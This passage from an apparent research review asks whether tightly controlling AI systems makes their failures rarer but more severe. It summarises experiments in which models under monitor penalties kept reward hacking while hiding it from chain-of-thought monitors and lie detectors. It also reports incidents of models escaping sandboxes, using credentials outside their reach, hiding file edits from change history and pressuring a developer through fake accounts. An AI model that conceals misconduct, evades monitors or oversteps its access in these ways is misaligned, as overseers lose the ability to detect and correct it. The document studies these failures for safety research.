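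Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a few documents, whereas being toxic or complying with harmful requests requires no exact knowledge. If they are right, filtering would do little about cheating or deception. It may still be possible to shape tendencies early, since *DETER* (2026) cites work in which building human preferences into initial training worked better than adding them by fine-tuning.

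Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about durability in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models to predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This weakened performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. But retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model.

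They estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under 100 dollars, given suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost over 200,000 dollars to make. Cheap recovery in the protein models doesn't show that the ability was latent. Maiwald and colleagues retrained the models on the kind of material that the filter had removed, so the models could have learned it for the first time.

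### Whether a returning behaviour does more harm

Suppression hides an ability that the system already has. Without suppression, anyone could have seen and used that ability, so its return normally restores an old danger rather than adding a new one. A behaviour that returns is worse than one that was never suppressed only if people have come to rely on its absence, or if it returns in many places at once.

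The best evidence on whether a suppressed behaviour rebounds comes from He and colleagues. They also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never had the broad fault or undergone suppression, on the same 18,000 examples of insecure code as the suppressed models. It then gave misaligned answers 26.5% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the model suppressed with supervised fine-tuning and 1.7% for the one suppressed with PEARL. None of the nine suppression methods they compared led to a higher rate than the original model's. These rates count bad answers and do not measure how much harm each would do. Maiwald and colleagues likewise state that they measured capability, not the ability to cause harm.

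Reliance on the model could still reverse the result. Suppose that people who know a model cheats check its work and catch nine in ten cheated answers, but stop checking once it seems fixed. At a cheating rate of 70.3%, they miss about 7 cheated answers per 100 questions. After supervised fine-tuning and some unrelated training, the rate is 11.1% and nobody is checking, so about 11 get through. After PEARL and the same unrelated training, about 4 do. If people stop checking, incomplete suppression would therefore do more harm than the known cheating, while better suppression would do less.

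Little is known about whether people respond in this way. Dubiński and colleagues warn that clean test results can create false confidence, and the sandbagging game shows that skilled testers can be wrong about a model, but neither study tracked what developers or users did next. The most serious mistake would be to publish a model's weights because its dangerous abilities seemed to be gone. Finding out whether this happens would require records of release decisions rather than more experiments on models.

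There is more evidence that a behaviour could return in many places. A company can repair a model that it hosts itself, but once the weights are public there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", according to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Many organisations fine-tune such copies, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken suppression, as it did in the narrow-trigger organism and in Llama 2. But Gemma hardly changed, and the broad fault became rarer in one of He and colleagues' models after unrelated training. Since organisations also retrain their copies at different times and on different material, a suppressed behaviour seems more likely to reappear in some copies than in all of them at once.

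## Experiments on penalising the signs of misconduct

If a suppressed behaviour returns, it does less damage when a monitor detects it quickly. But developers can also use a monitor in training, by lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flags something. The model may then behave better, or it may learn to misbehave without being flagged. Researchers have tested this second outcome, concealment, more directly on AI models than any other route to worse failures.

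### Watching a model and training on the verdict

A monitor that only watches a model does not change the model's weights. It flags suspicious actions, and a person or program decides how to respond. If flagged answers are penalised during training, the weights change to make those answers less likely. The number of flagged cases is the number of actual cases of misconduct times the share that the monitor detects. Training can lower either one, and either change reduces the penalty equally.

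Suppose a model cheats on 200 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor with no false alarms detects 90% of the cheating. The table shows three possible outcomes after the developer adds a penalty.

| | Actual cheating | Share detected | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| The model cheats less | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| The model shows less | 200 | 9% | 18 | 182 |
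| Some of each | 60 | 30% | 18 | 42 |

Flagged cases fall by 90% in every row. In the last row, the model cheats 70% less, but the number of unnoticed cases doubles. Flags alone don't let a developer tell these outcomes apart.

A larger penalty doesn't remove the problem. If undetected cheating earns *G* more reward than honest work and each flag subtracts *λ*, cheating has the higher average reward when *λd* is less than *G*, where *d* is the chance of detection. Raising *λ* lowers the average reward for cheating at the current *d*, but it also increases the reward the model gains by lowering *d*.

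### Cheating that continued out of sight

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first large demonstration in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks where it could earn the reward by cheating. A monitor read the model's chain of thought, and the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. They measured actual cheating separately and used that measure only to evaluate the result.

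*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. The visible evidence of cheating can therefore disappear faster than the cheating itself, as *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) puts it. This finding is about concealment and doesn't mean that the penalty made the model cheat more than it would have without one.

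Google later ran a version of this experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

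These percentages measure different things. The 61% is a relative fall in how often hacking-related terms appeared. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the reward hacks, not of all the model's answers. Over the same training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, which is also a relative change. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

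If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Open hacks fell by only about a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while silent hacks quadrupled, from 11 to 46. If open hacks had fallen by 61%, the total would have dropped by nearly half, which is hard to reconcile with the 26% rise. The terminology probably became rarer because the model mentioned fewer hacks and also mentioned each one less often.

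Google also had a comparable run from after it changed the penalty to ignore the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the affected run. It is not evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because the comparison covers only mentions of hacking, and reinforcement learning often increases hacking anyway. The affected run was small and produced no model that Google released.

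### The same score with little or much cheating

Zhou and Tao asked whether a low score on the monitor at least indicates that a penalty has worked. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming problems. For each problem, the model could see one test and was rewarded for passing it. The usual way to cheat was to write code that passed only that test, so the researchers used hidden tests to detect it.

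Two of the monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since this kind of cheat is available immediately and a real solution has to be worked out. One checked at five points in the reasoning and the other at a single point. The third monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Before training, when given one cheating answer and one honest answer, each monitor rated the cheating answer as more suspicious 73–78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

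The researchers then used each monitor as a penalty in three training runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines the random choices made during training).

| Monitor used as penalty | Final answers that cheated, by run | Typical final score on that monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 98% | – |
| Probe | 95%, 97%, 96% | Almost zero |
| Early answer, five points | 16%, 94%, 88% | Zero |
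| Early answer, one point | 93%, 13%, 9% | Zero |

In all six runs with an early-answer penalty, the median answer scored exactly zero, even though the rate of cheating ranged from 9% to 94%. Average scores were no more useful for detecting cheating, since the run with the most cheating under the single-point monitor had the lowest average suspicion.

The probe failed because the training software read it at a different position in the text from the one where the researchers had validated it. At that position, it returned almost zero whatever the model did. A developer who looked only at the probe's readings would have seen no sign of cheating from the first recorded step onward, even though the run ended in almost constant cheating. The valve light at Three Mile Island was misleading in a similar way.

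Three runs per monitor are enough to show that a zero score can occur alongside heavy cheating, but not how often this happens. A zero was also easy to reach, because the penalty depended only on how each answer compared with other answers to the same problem, not on an absolute standard.

None of the nine monitored runs cheated more than the unmonitored one, and three cheated far less. In those three, 70–79% of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs that cheated heavily. The penalty did not make the model worse in these runs, but a developer would have seen the same reassuring score in every case and might have trusted all of the models equally, including those that cheated heavily.

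### When penalties made models more honest

Several studies have looked at what determines whether a model is honest or conceals its misconduct. One factor is whether its rewards conflict. Zhou and Tao summarise work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that a model can keep an unwanted behaviour but stop discussing it when the reward for results favours the behaviour and the reward for reasoning penalises any mention of it. The model then earns the most reward by cheating without saying so. MacDiarmid's experiment at Anthropic involved a similar conflict.

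How much the monitor catches and how the model learns also matter. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, and trained a lie detector on the internal activity of a Llama model. They then trained models with a score of 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected lie. The table includes the average score lying would have earned if the detector had missed lies at random.

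| Share of lies the detector caught | How the model learned | Average score for lying, if misses were random | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | From its own attempts | −0.85 | 8% |
| 57% | From its own attempts | 0.29 | 93% |
| 82% | From prepared pairs of answers | −0.46 | 15% |

The detector missed some kinds of lie more than others, and a model that learns from its own attempts can find those kinds and mostly produce them. If the misses had been random, lying would have stopped being worthwhile once the detector found more than a third of the lies, and every one of these models should have learned to tell the truth. Models that learned from their own attempts switched abruptly to lying, with more than 85% of answers deceptive once the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. Models that learned from prepared answers had much less opportunity to search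 for gaps in the detector, and they lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour, as developers often do, also helped; the model here started out honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong drift penalty brought deception close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same pattern in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which Zhou and Tao drew on for their experiment. Training there produced honest models when both the drift penalty and the detector penalty were strong enough. Zhou and Tao used a weak drift penalty, so their runs are close to a worst case.

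The most practical study is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a model with 4 billion weights, ten times for each set-up, on coding problems where it could overwrite the tests. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors judged its answers or its internal activity. In most runs with simple penalties, the model still ended up cheating.

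To find out why, the researchers built artificial monitors that took the correct verdicts and reversed some at random. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real ones that were at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern to learn. Four AI judges performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once it began. Testing a monitor on old examples is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will work when used to penalise cheating.

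When penalties were light or infrequent, the model kept cheating and incurred them. Heavy penalties reduced cheating more but led more often to evasion, and in one of the heaviest set-ups 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set, probably because honest attempts succeeded often enough to compete with cheating.

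Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In medical chat, where a model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, improved monitors reduced this flattery to the level of a model trained without that incentive. In writing biographies, a better AI judge eliminated the extra made-up facts, while a probe helped little. The researchers stress that no method removed cheating completely without some loss of performance.

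*hacktrace* (2026) also reports that strong penalties worked and weak ones failed. In its best result, only 1.5% of the answers that passed the visible tests were cheats. Answers that passed both the visible tests and a hidden check rose to 16–17% of attempts, compared with 3–6% without a penalty, so the model had not simply become better at hiding cheats from the monitor.

So penalties can work, and training against a monitor does not always teach concealment. But success depends on conditions a developer may not be able to check. A monitor's detection rate on a model's future misconduct is unknown until the misconduct happens, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong tether to the original model is practical for the largest models.

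### Admissions of failure that training leaves to chance

Concealment can also arise when nobody penalises openness. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to report its failures, and trained it 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions and did not directly reward or penalise admissions of failure.

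The finished models were about equally good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49% of them, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing only how the computer grouped its arithmetic, which makes no mathematical difference, moved that share between 19% and 85%. When the researchers continued training one half-trained model ten times with different random choices, the share ranged from 11% to 88%. Across the 20 runs, the models presented between 9% and 28% of their failures as successes, which is worse than not admitting them.

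The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% before training to 63% after, and half the runs ended above the starting level. But two models with the same test scores can differ greatly in how much they tell an overseer, and the developer won't know which kind it has without measuring admissions directly.

More control seems to be the remedy here. When training only loosely specified the use of a harmless stock phrase, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Keeping the small models close to their earlier behaviour on failed answers also made their admissions more consistent, but they then solved fewer puzzles.

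Zhou and Tao's results differed by more than 80 percentage points between runs that should have been alike, which is a reason for caution about experiments that compare single runs. Google compared one penalised run with one other. The change in what the model mentioned was large and in the expected direction, but two runs are too few to show how much of it would recur.

### Monitors kept out of training

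A common proposal is to train against one monitor and keep another in reserve. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, and Zhou and Tao regard an independent check on behaviour as necessary. Zhou and Tao's hidden tests, which were not used to calculate the penalty, exposed every run that had learned to cheat while keeping a zero score.

Even the original monitor sometimes remains partly useful. Many of the lies that got past Cundy and Gleave's weaker detector still received much higher scores than truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

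But a monitor held in reserve may share the weakness of the one used in training. Wong and colleagues studied models trained against one AI judge, whose accuracy on them had dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in the training also dropped, by 30–34%. This is a common-cause failure, so the number of monitors is a poor measure of protection. Hidden tests are safer because they check what the code does rather than how it looks to a judge, but many kinds of misconduct have no equivalent test.

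A developer that keeps penalties away from the chain of thought, as Google does, still can't count on readable reasoning. Zhou and Tao cite work in which training on outputs alone made a model's reasoning less revealing, and the effect spread to tasks outside the training. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitors often missed reward hacking after models had trained on a faulty reward. No combination of model and task scored above 0.34 on a measure of monitorability that can reach 1, and a stronger monitor raised the scores only slightly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

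If the reserve monitor detects misconduct, the developer can discard the model and train others until one passes. This selects for models that pass the monitor, but far more weakly than a penalty at every training step. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that conceals misconduct, and the monitor catches 80% of these models with no false alarms. About 2% of the models that pass will then be concealing misconduct, down from 10% without the monitor. Discarding models doesn't train new ones to evade the monitor, unless the developer also adjusts the training each time in whatever way stops the alarm.

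### How later detection could make failures worse

Concealment affects severity because monitoring often prevents harm by interrupting it. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), detection can trigger automated safeguards or human review, and the potential harm from an agent grows with its access and the stakes of its task. Suppose an agent plans to copy customer records to an unauthorised location at 1,000 records a minute. If its reasoning reveals the plan, a monitor can stop it before any records leave. If the monitor detects only the traffic, and does so after five minutes, the agent has already copied 5,000 records. If nobody finds out until a day later, it has copied 1.44 million.

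Delay in detecting misconduct matters much less when other limits cap the damage. An agent that can reach only 5,000 records can damage no more than that, however long it goes unnoticed. If the harm happens all at once, as when an agent deletes a database, noticing it soon afterwards may not help much. Losing the earlier warning signs matters more in that case, and those are the signs that a penalty on written reasoning is most likely to remove.

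Whether the penalty makes people worse off depends on how much misconduct it prevents and how much more harm silent misconduct does than open misconduct. Suppose, using Google's shares, that 11.2% of incidents are silent without the penalty and 36.4% with it, and that an open incident does one unit of harm and a silent one does ten. Average harm per incident then rises from 2.0 to 4.3 units, so the weak claim is true. Total harm falls only if the penalty also prevents more than 53% of incidents. Even if only silent incidents did harm, preventing 69% would be enough to break even. The best penalties in these experiments cut cheating by more than that, but the ones that failed fell far short.

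The factor of ten is invented, and no experiment in this group has measured the real one. Wong and colleagues, Cundy and Gleave, and Zhou and Tao all counted how often models misbehaved on exercises where cheating hurts nobody. Baker and colleagues and Google reported what the model did and disclosed, but not how long misconduct continued before somebody stopped it. Good evidence supports one part of the case for the strong claim, that training can remove the signs of misconduct without removing the misconduct. It is still an inference that this makes severe failures larger or more frequent.

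To test whether tight control makes failures rarer but more severe, researchers could train copies of one agent with and without a penalty on signs of misconduct, repeating the training with enough random seeds to account for chance. All the copies would then work on long tasks in a simulated company, where a monitor that played no part in the training could stop them. The researchers would record how much simulated damage each copy did before the monitor stepped in, or over the whole run if it never did.

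## What developers report about rare failures in their strongest models

A model in real use can do harm that one cheating on a programming exercise cannot, such as destroying someone's work or breaking into someone's computer. Developers' reports of such incidents are therefore the most direct evidence on severity, although they don't come from experiments. The most relevant report concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered in April 2026 only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which describes its abilities and safety test results, calls it the best-aligned model the company had released on almost every measure, but also probably the greatest alignment-related risk.

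### The experienced guide

Anthropic explains how both can be true by comparing two mountaineering guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the experienced one for harder climbs and follow that guide to more dangerous places. The added danger can outweigh the added care. In this comparison a fall is possible but not certain, whereas the climber in Cappelen and colleagues' argument is certain to fall.

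Anthropic gives three reasons why a more capable model can be riskier. It can do more harm when it misbehaves, especially if it is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Its methods are often hard for an ordinary user to follow, which makes casual oversight harder. And because it can do more useful work alone, people have a reason to give it more access and watch it less.

Suppose a new model fails half as often per task as the old one, people give it twice as many tasks, and its wider access makes each failure three times as harmful. The number of failures stays the same, but total harm triples.

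Anthropic reports that reckless or destructive actions by Mythos Preview were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. This is about as close as a developer has come to stating that failures have become rarer but more severe. However, the new model differs from older ones in ability and use as well as in how tightly Anthropic controlled it.

### What happened in early use

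All the severe incidents Anthropic describes involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher. The model did so, and gained broad internet access from a machine that was meant to reach only a few services. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

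Other incidents disrupted ordinary work. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. It published an employee's material against their wishes. It also found login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept out of its reach.

In a few incidents, the model hid what it had done. For example, it got around a restriction on editing files and then kept its edits out of the change history. Anthropic estimates that such cases occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing of earlier versions. Its automated monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts, and none by the final version.

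Anthropic did not know how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff. The model had first passed a 24-hour safety review, the company's first of this kind. Anthropic's automated tests had trouble reproducing the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. Researchers had seen somewhat similar cheating during training, but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real use.

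Anthropic then changed the training several times with these incidents in mind. It counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all before the final version. The final model still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but Anthropic had not seen it repeat the severe misconduct. This is the opposite of what selection would produce. If the training stopped a larger share of severe failures than of minor ones, the average failure became less harmful, and even the weak claim is false for this stage of training.

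Incident counts for different versions are hard to compare without knowing how much people used each one. Suppose the earlier versions caused 36 incidents and the final version caused 2, but people used the final version only a tenth as much. At the old rate, we would expect 3.6 incidents from the final version, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 30% of the time.

Behaviours related to deception were less than half as common in Mythos Preview as in Claude Opus 4.6, the previous strongest model, but one external test gives some reason for concern about severity. When testers began a session with text in which the model had already sabotaged its safeguards, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. The two figures come from different tests, so nobody knows whether they can be combined. If a model started sabotage half as often and continued it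 twice as often, it would complete it about as often as before.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 followed in June. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

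UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in response. Staff tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how they design the tests before resuming most of the work (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Anthropic's system card for the next model, Mythos 5.1, describes unwanted actions that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The company believes these were attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

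Anthropic later put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The table lists those results with the other figures.

| Model | Setting | How often it misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier versions | Internal testing, concealment only | Under 0.001% of interactions |
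| Mythos 5 | UK AISI cyber tests with internet access | 21% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Weakened sandbox | 39% of scenarios |
| Mythos 5.1 | Monitored completions | Under 0.01% |
| Opus 5.5 | Weakened sandbox | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Mythos 5.2 | Weakened sandbox | 3.1% of scenarios |

Only the results from the weakened sandbox are directly comparable. The others measure different behaviour in different settings, so they don't show that Mythos 5 was thousands of times worse than Mythos Preview. In the sandbox, misconduct fell almost 13-fold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The remaining cases would have to be about 13 times as harmful on average for the total harm per scenario to stay the same, and the percentages don't measure harm.

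Although misconduct in a test fell, Anthropic's rating of the overall risk from misaligned behaviour rose from "very low" for Mythos Preview to "low" for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the latest rating. The comparison with the guides would predict both the fall in misconduct and the higher rating, though the ratings are judgements, not measurements of harm.

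### Serious incidents with weak or missing controls

Other breaches also happened when safeguards were off or containment had failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened in security tests built by the same partner. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

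*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case, in which a model under development hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake. OpenAI's models had reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face.

These cases don't show that tight control makes failures worse, because control was weak or missing in all of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents and the UK AISI one to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. None of these is a side effect of excessive control. The cases do show the danger of relying on a control that isn't working, because testers who believe a model is sealed off have little reason to limit what it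 attacks.

OpenAI's response to its incidents shows that a developer that tightly controls its models can still learn from small failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume, which caused expensive delays. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

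Another pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It has since run frontier training without live internet access and added a central system for halting models. During the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

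The September breach came after OpenAI had tightened its controls, yet it seems to have been less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face. The company still treated it as a warning, so tight control doesn't always deprive developers of warnings. But two incidents don't establish a trend, and OpenAI might have responded less strongly if it had not just been through a worse incident.

An incident at UK AISI is another example of control limiting the damage. In one of the institute's cyber tests, a configuration mistake made a model's task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI says the attempt caused no damage and leaked no information. The Decoder reports that the attempt might have worked against less secure systems.

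### Training, ability and trust

Anthropic attributes the risk from Mythos Preview to greater capability and new uses, not to suppression. In every test that separated a model's tendencies from its abilities, all the versions the company had used seemed less risky than Opus 4.6. OpenAI found that models able to work for a long time also have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, because they keep trying.

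But Anthropic's account of how its staff used Mythos Preview is compatible with the strong claim. The company writes that the model reached unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment, and that staff "accordingly" used it broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. If safety training helped make the model reliable, it also contributed to this wider use.

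A made-up example separates these effects. Suppose a model fails on 10 of every 10,000 tasks without extra safety training and on 1 with it. A failure does 1 unit of harm when the model has narrow access and 20 units when it has wide access. The table gives the total harm per 10,000 tasks.

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra safety training | 10 | 200 |
| With extra safety training | 1 | 20 |

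Training cuts the harm by 90% at either level of access. But a developer who trains the model and then widens its access doubles the harm, from 10 units to 20. Whether the training is to blame depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have widened access anyway because the model was useful, the training prevented 180 units of harm. If the developer would have kept access narrow, the training led to 10 extra units.

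Anthropic's report gives usefulness as a reason people supervise a model less closely, whatever its safety record, but it also links Anthropic's wider use of the model to the model's good behaviour. That link gives the strong claim some support, but the report offers no evidence that training made the model store up or conceal more harmful failures.

The best outcome in the example comes from keeping both the training and the narrow access, so the example also isn't a reason to train models less. Anthropic did part of this when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse damage.

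### Isolating the effect of control

To find out how control affects failures, a developer would have to vary safety training and access separately. It could take two copies of a model, give only one extra safety training, and run both on the same tasks, first with narrow access and then with wide access. Monitoring would have to stay the same throughout, and the people grading the harm would not know which copy had caused it.

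The earlier and later versions of Mythos Preview nearly provide the first half of this comparison, because they are the same model before and after changes in training. But the figures would have to cover how long staff used each version, what it could access and how closely people watched it. Otherwise, a fall in severe incidents could be due to less risky tasks or better supervision.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos offer another comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Pogorelec describes how Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research requests, and passes them to an older model. Any difference between the two can't come from different weights, but it could come from their users, because organisations have to apply for access to Mythos and may give it more dangerous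 work. To rule that out, Anthropic would have to assign tasks from the same set to Fable and Mythos at random. Even then, the result would mostly concern safeguards against misuse by people, and might not apply to training that discourages a model's own misconduct.

The number of blocked requests can't replace such a comparison. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, but Anthropic considers the two models' safeguards equally robust. A safeguard can block fewer requests because it makes fewer mistakes, because users have changed what they ask, or because it has become weaker.

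Testing the effect of trust would take an experiment on people. Researchers could give comparable teams the same model but different accounts of its safety record, then measure how much access each team grants and how often it checks the model's work. The model could work in a simulated company to avoid real harm. If the record made no difference, wider use would be due to capability alone. If teams told of a better record granted far more access, researchers could estimate how much of the benefit of training the extra access cancels out.

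### When models recognise a test

The fall in sandbox misconduct from 39% to 3.1% may partly reflect the model's ability to recognise tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation.

There is plenty of evidence that models notice when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently as a result. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*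 (2026).

Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognizing a test affects what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge scored each one. Awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum contributor cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

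The missing estimate matters a great deal for the sandbox result. Suppose recognition also shaped the model's choices in 43% of sandbox scenarios, and always prevented misconduct when it did. If recognition was equally likely to shape its choices in every scenario, Mythos 5.2 would have misbehaved in about 5.4% of scenarios without it, still far less often than Mythos 5. But if recognition shaped its choices only in scenarios where it would otherwise have misbehaved, the underlying rate would be about 46%, and the apparent improvement would not be real.

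A model that thinks it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in real use. It may attack targets more freely if it believes they are part of an exercise, and the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents encouraged that belief. If the belief is wrong, the attacks can harm real targets. This is another reason to measure the effect directly, for instance by giving a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test.

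### Which failures reach the public record

Developers also choose which failures to look for and publish. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access, and found the fourth break-in among them in August, seven months after it happened. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

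That is reassuring about the number of such break-ins, but four in 481 million is not the chance that a model with internet access will break into something, because most of the transcripts came from other kinds of work and many models could not reach a real target. A meaningful rate would count only the sessions in which a break-in was possible.

Selective publication can also make failures look rarer but worse, because leaving out minor failures raises the average severity of those recorded. This can happen even when system cards aren't misleading, since few readers want a list of every trivial mistake.

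In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. But it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misconduct limited to particular circumstances may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. If so, the failures missing from its records could be worse than the ones in them.

Outside testers reduce reliance on developers' own reports, but many of them count misconduct without grading its harm. Suppose one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60%. Both would do the same harm per run if each case of cheating by the first were 60 times as harmful as one by the second. A difference that large seems unlikely on similar tasks, but counts alone can't rule it out.

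METR, an organisation that tests AI models, considers severity in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The catalogue highlights incidents that came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a copy running outside its operator's control. It describes 25 incidents involving both overreach and deception, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in these incidents succeeded in disabling monitors or erasing the evidence from logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR collected the incidents from several sources, including 18 from its own tests of models' abilities, so the catalogue can't show how often such failures occur. Researchers could compare severe failures under tight and loose control if a catalogue also recorded which controls were active, what access each agent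 had and how many similar tasks went well.

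## When many systems depend on the same safeguard

Developers' incident reports usually describe a single model misbehaving, but when many systems share a safeguard, one fault in it can make them all fail at once. Control can then replace frequent small failures with a rare large one, even if nothing builds up beforehand and no model hides anything.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

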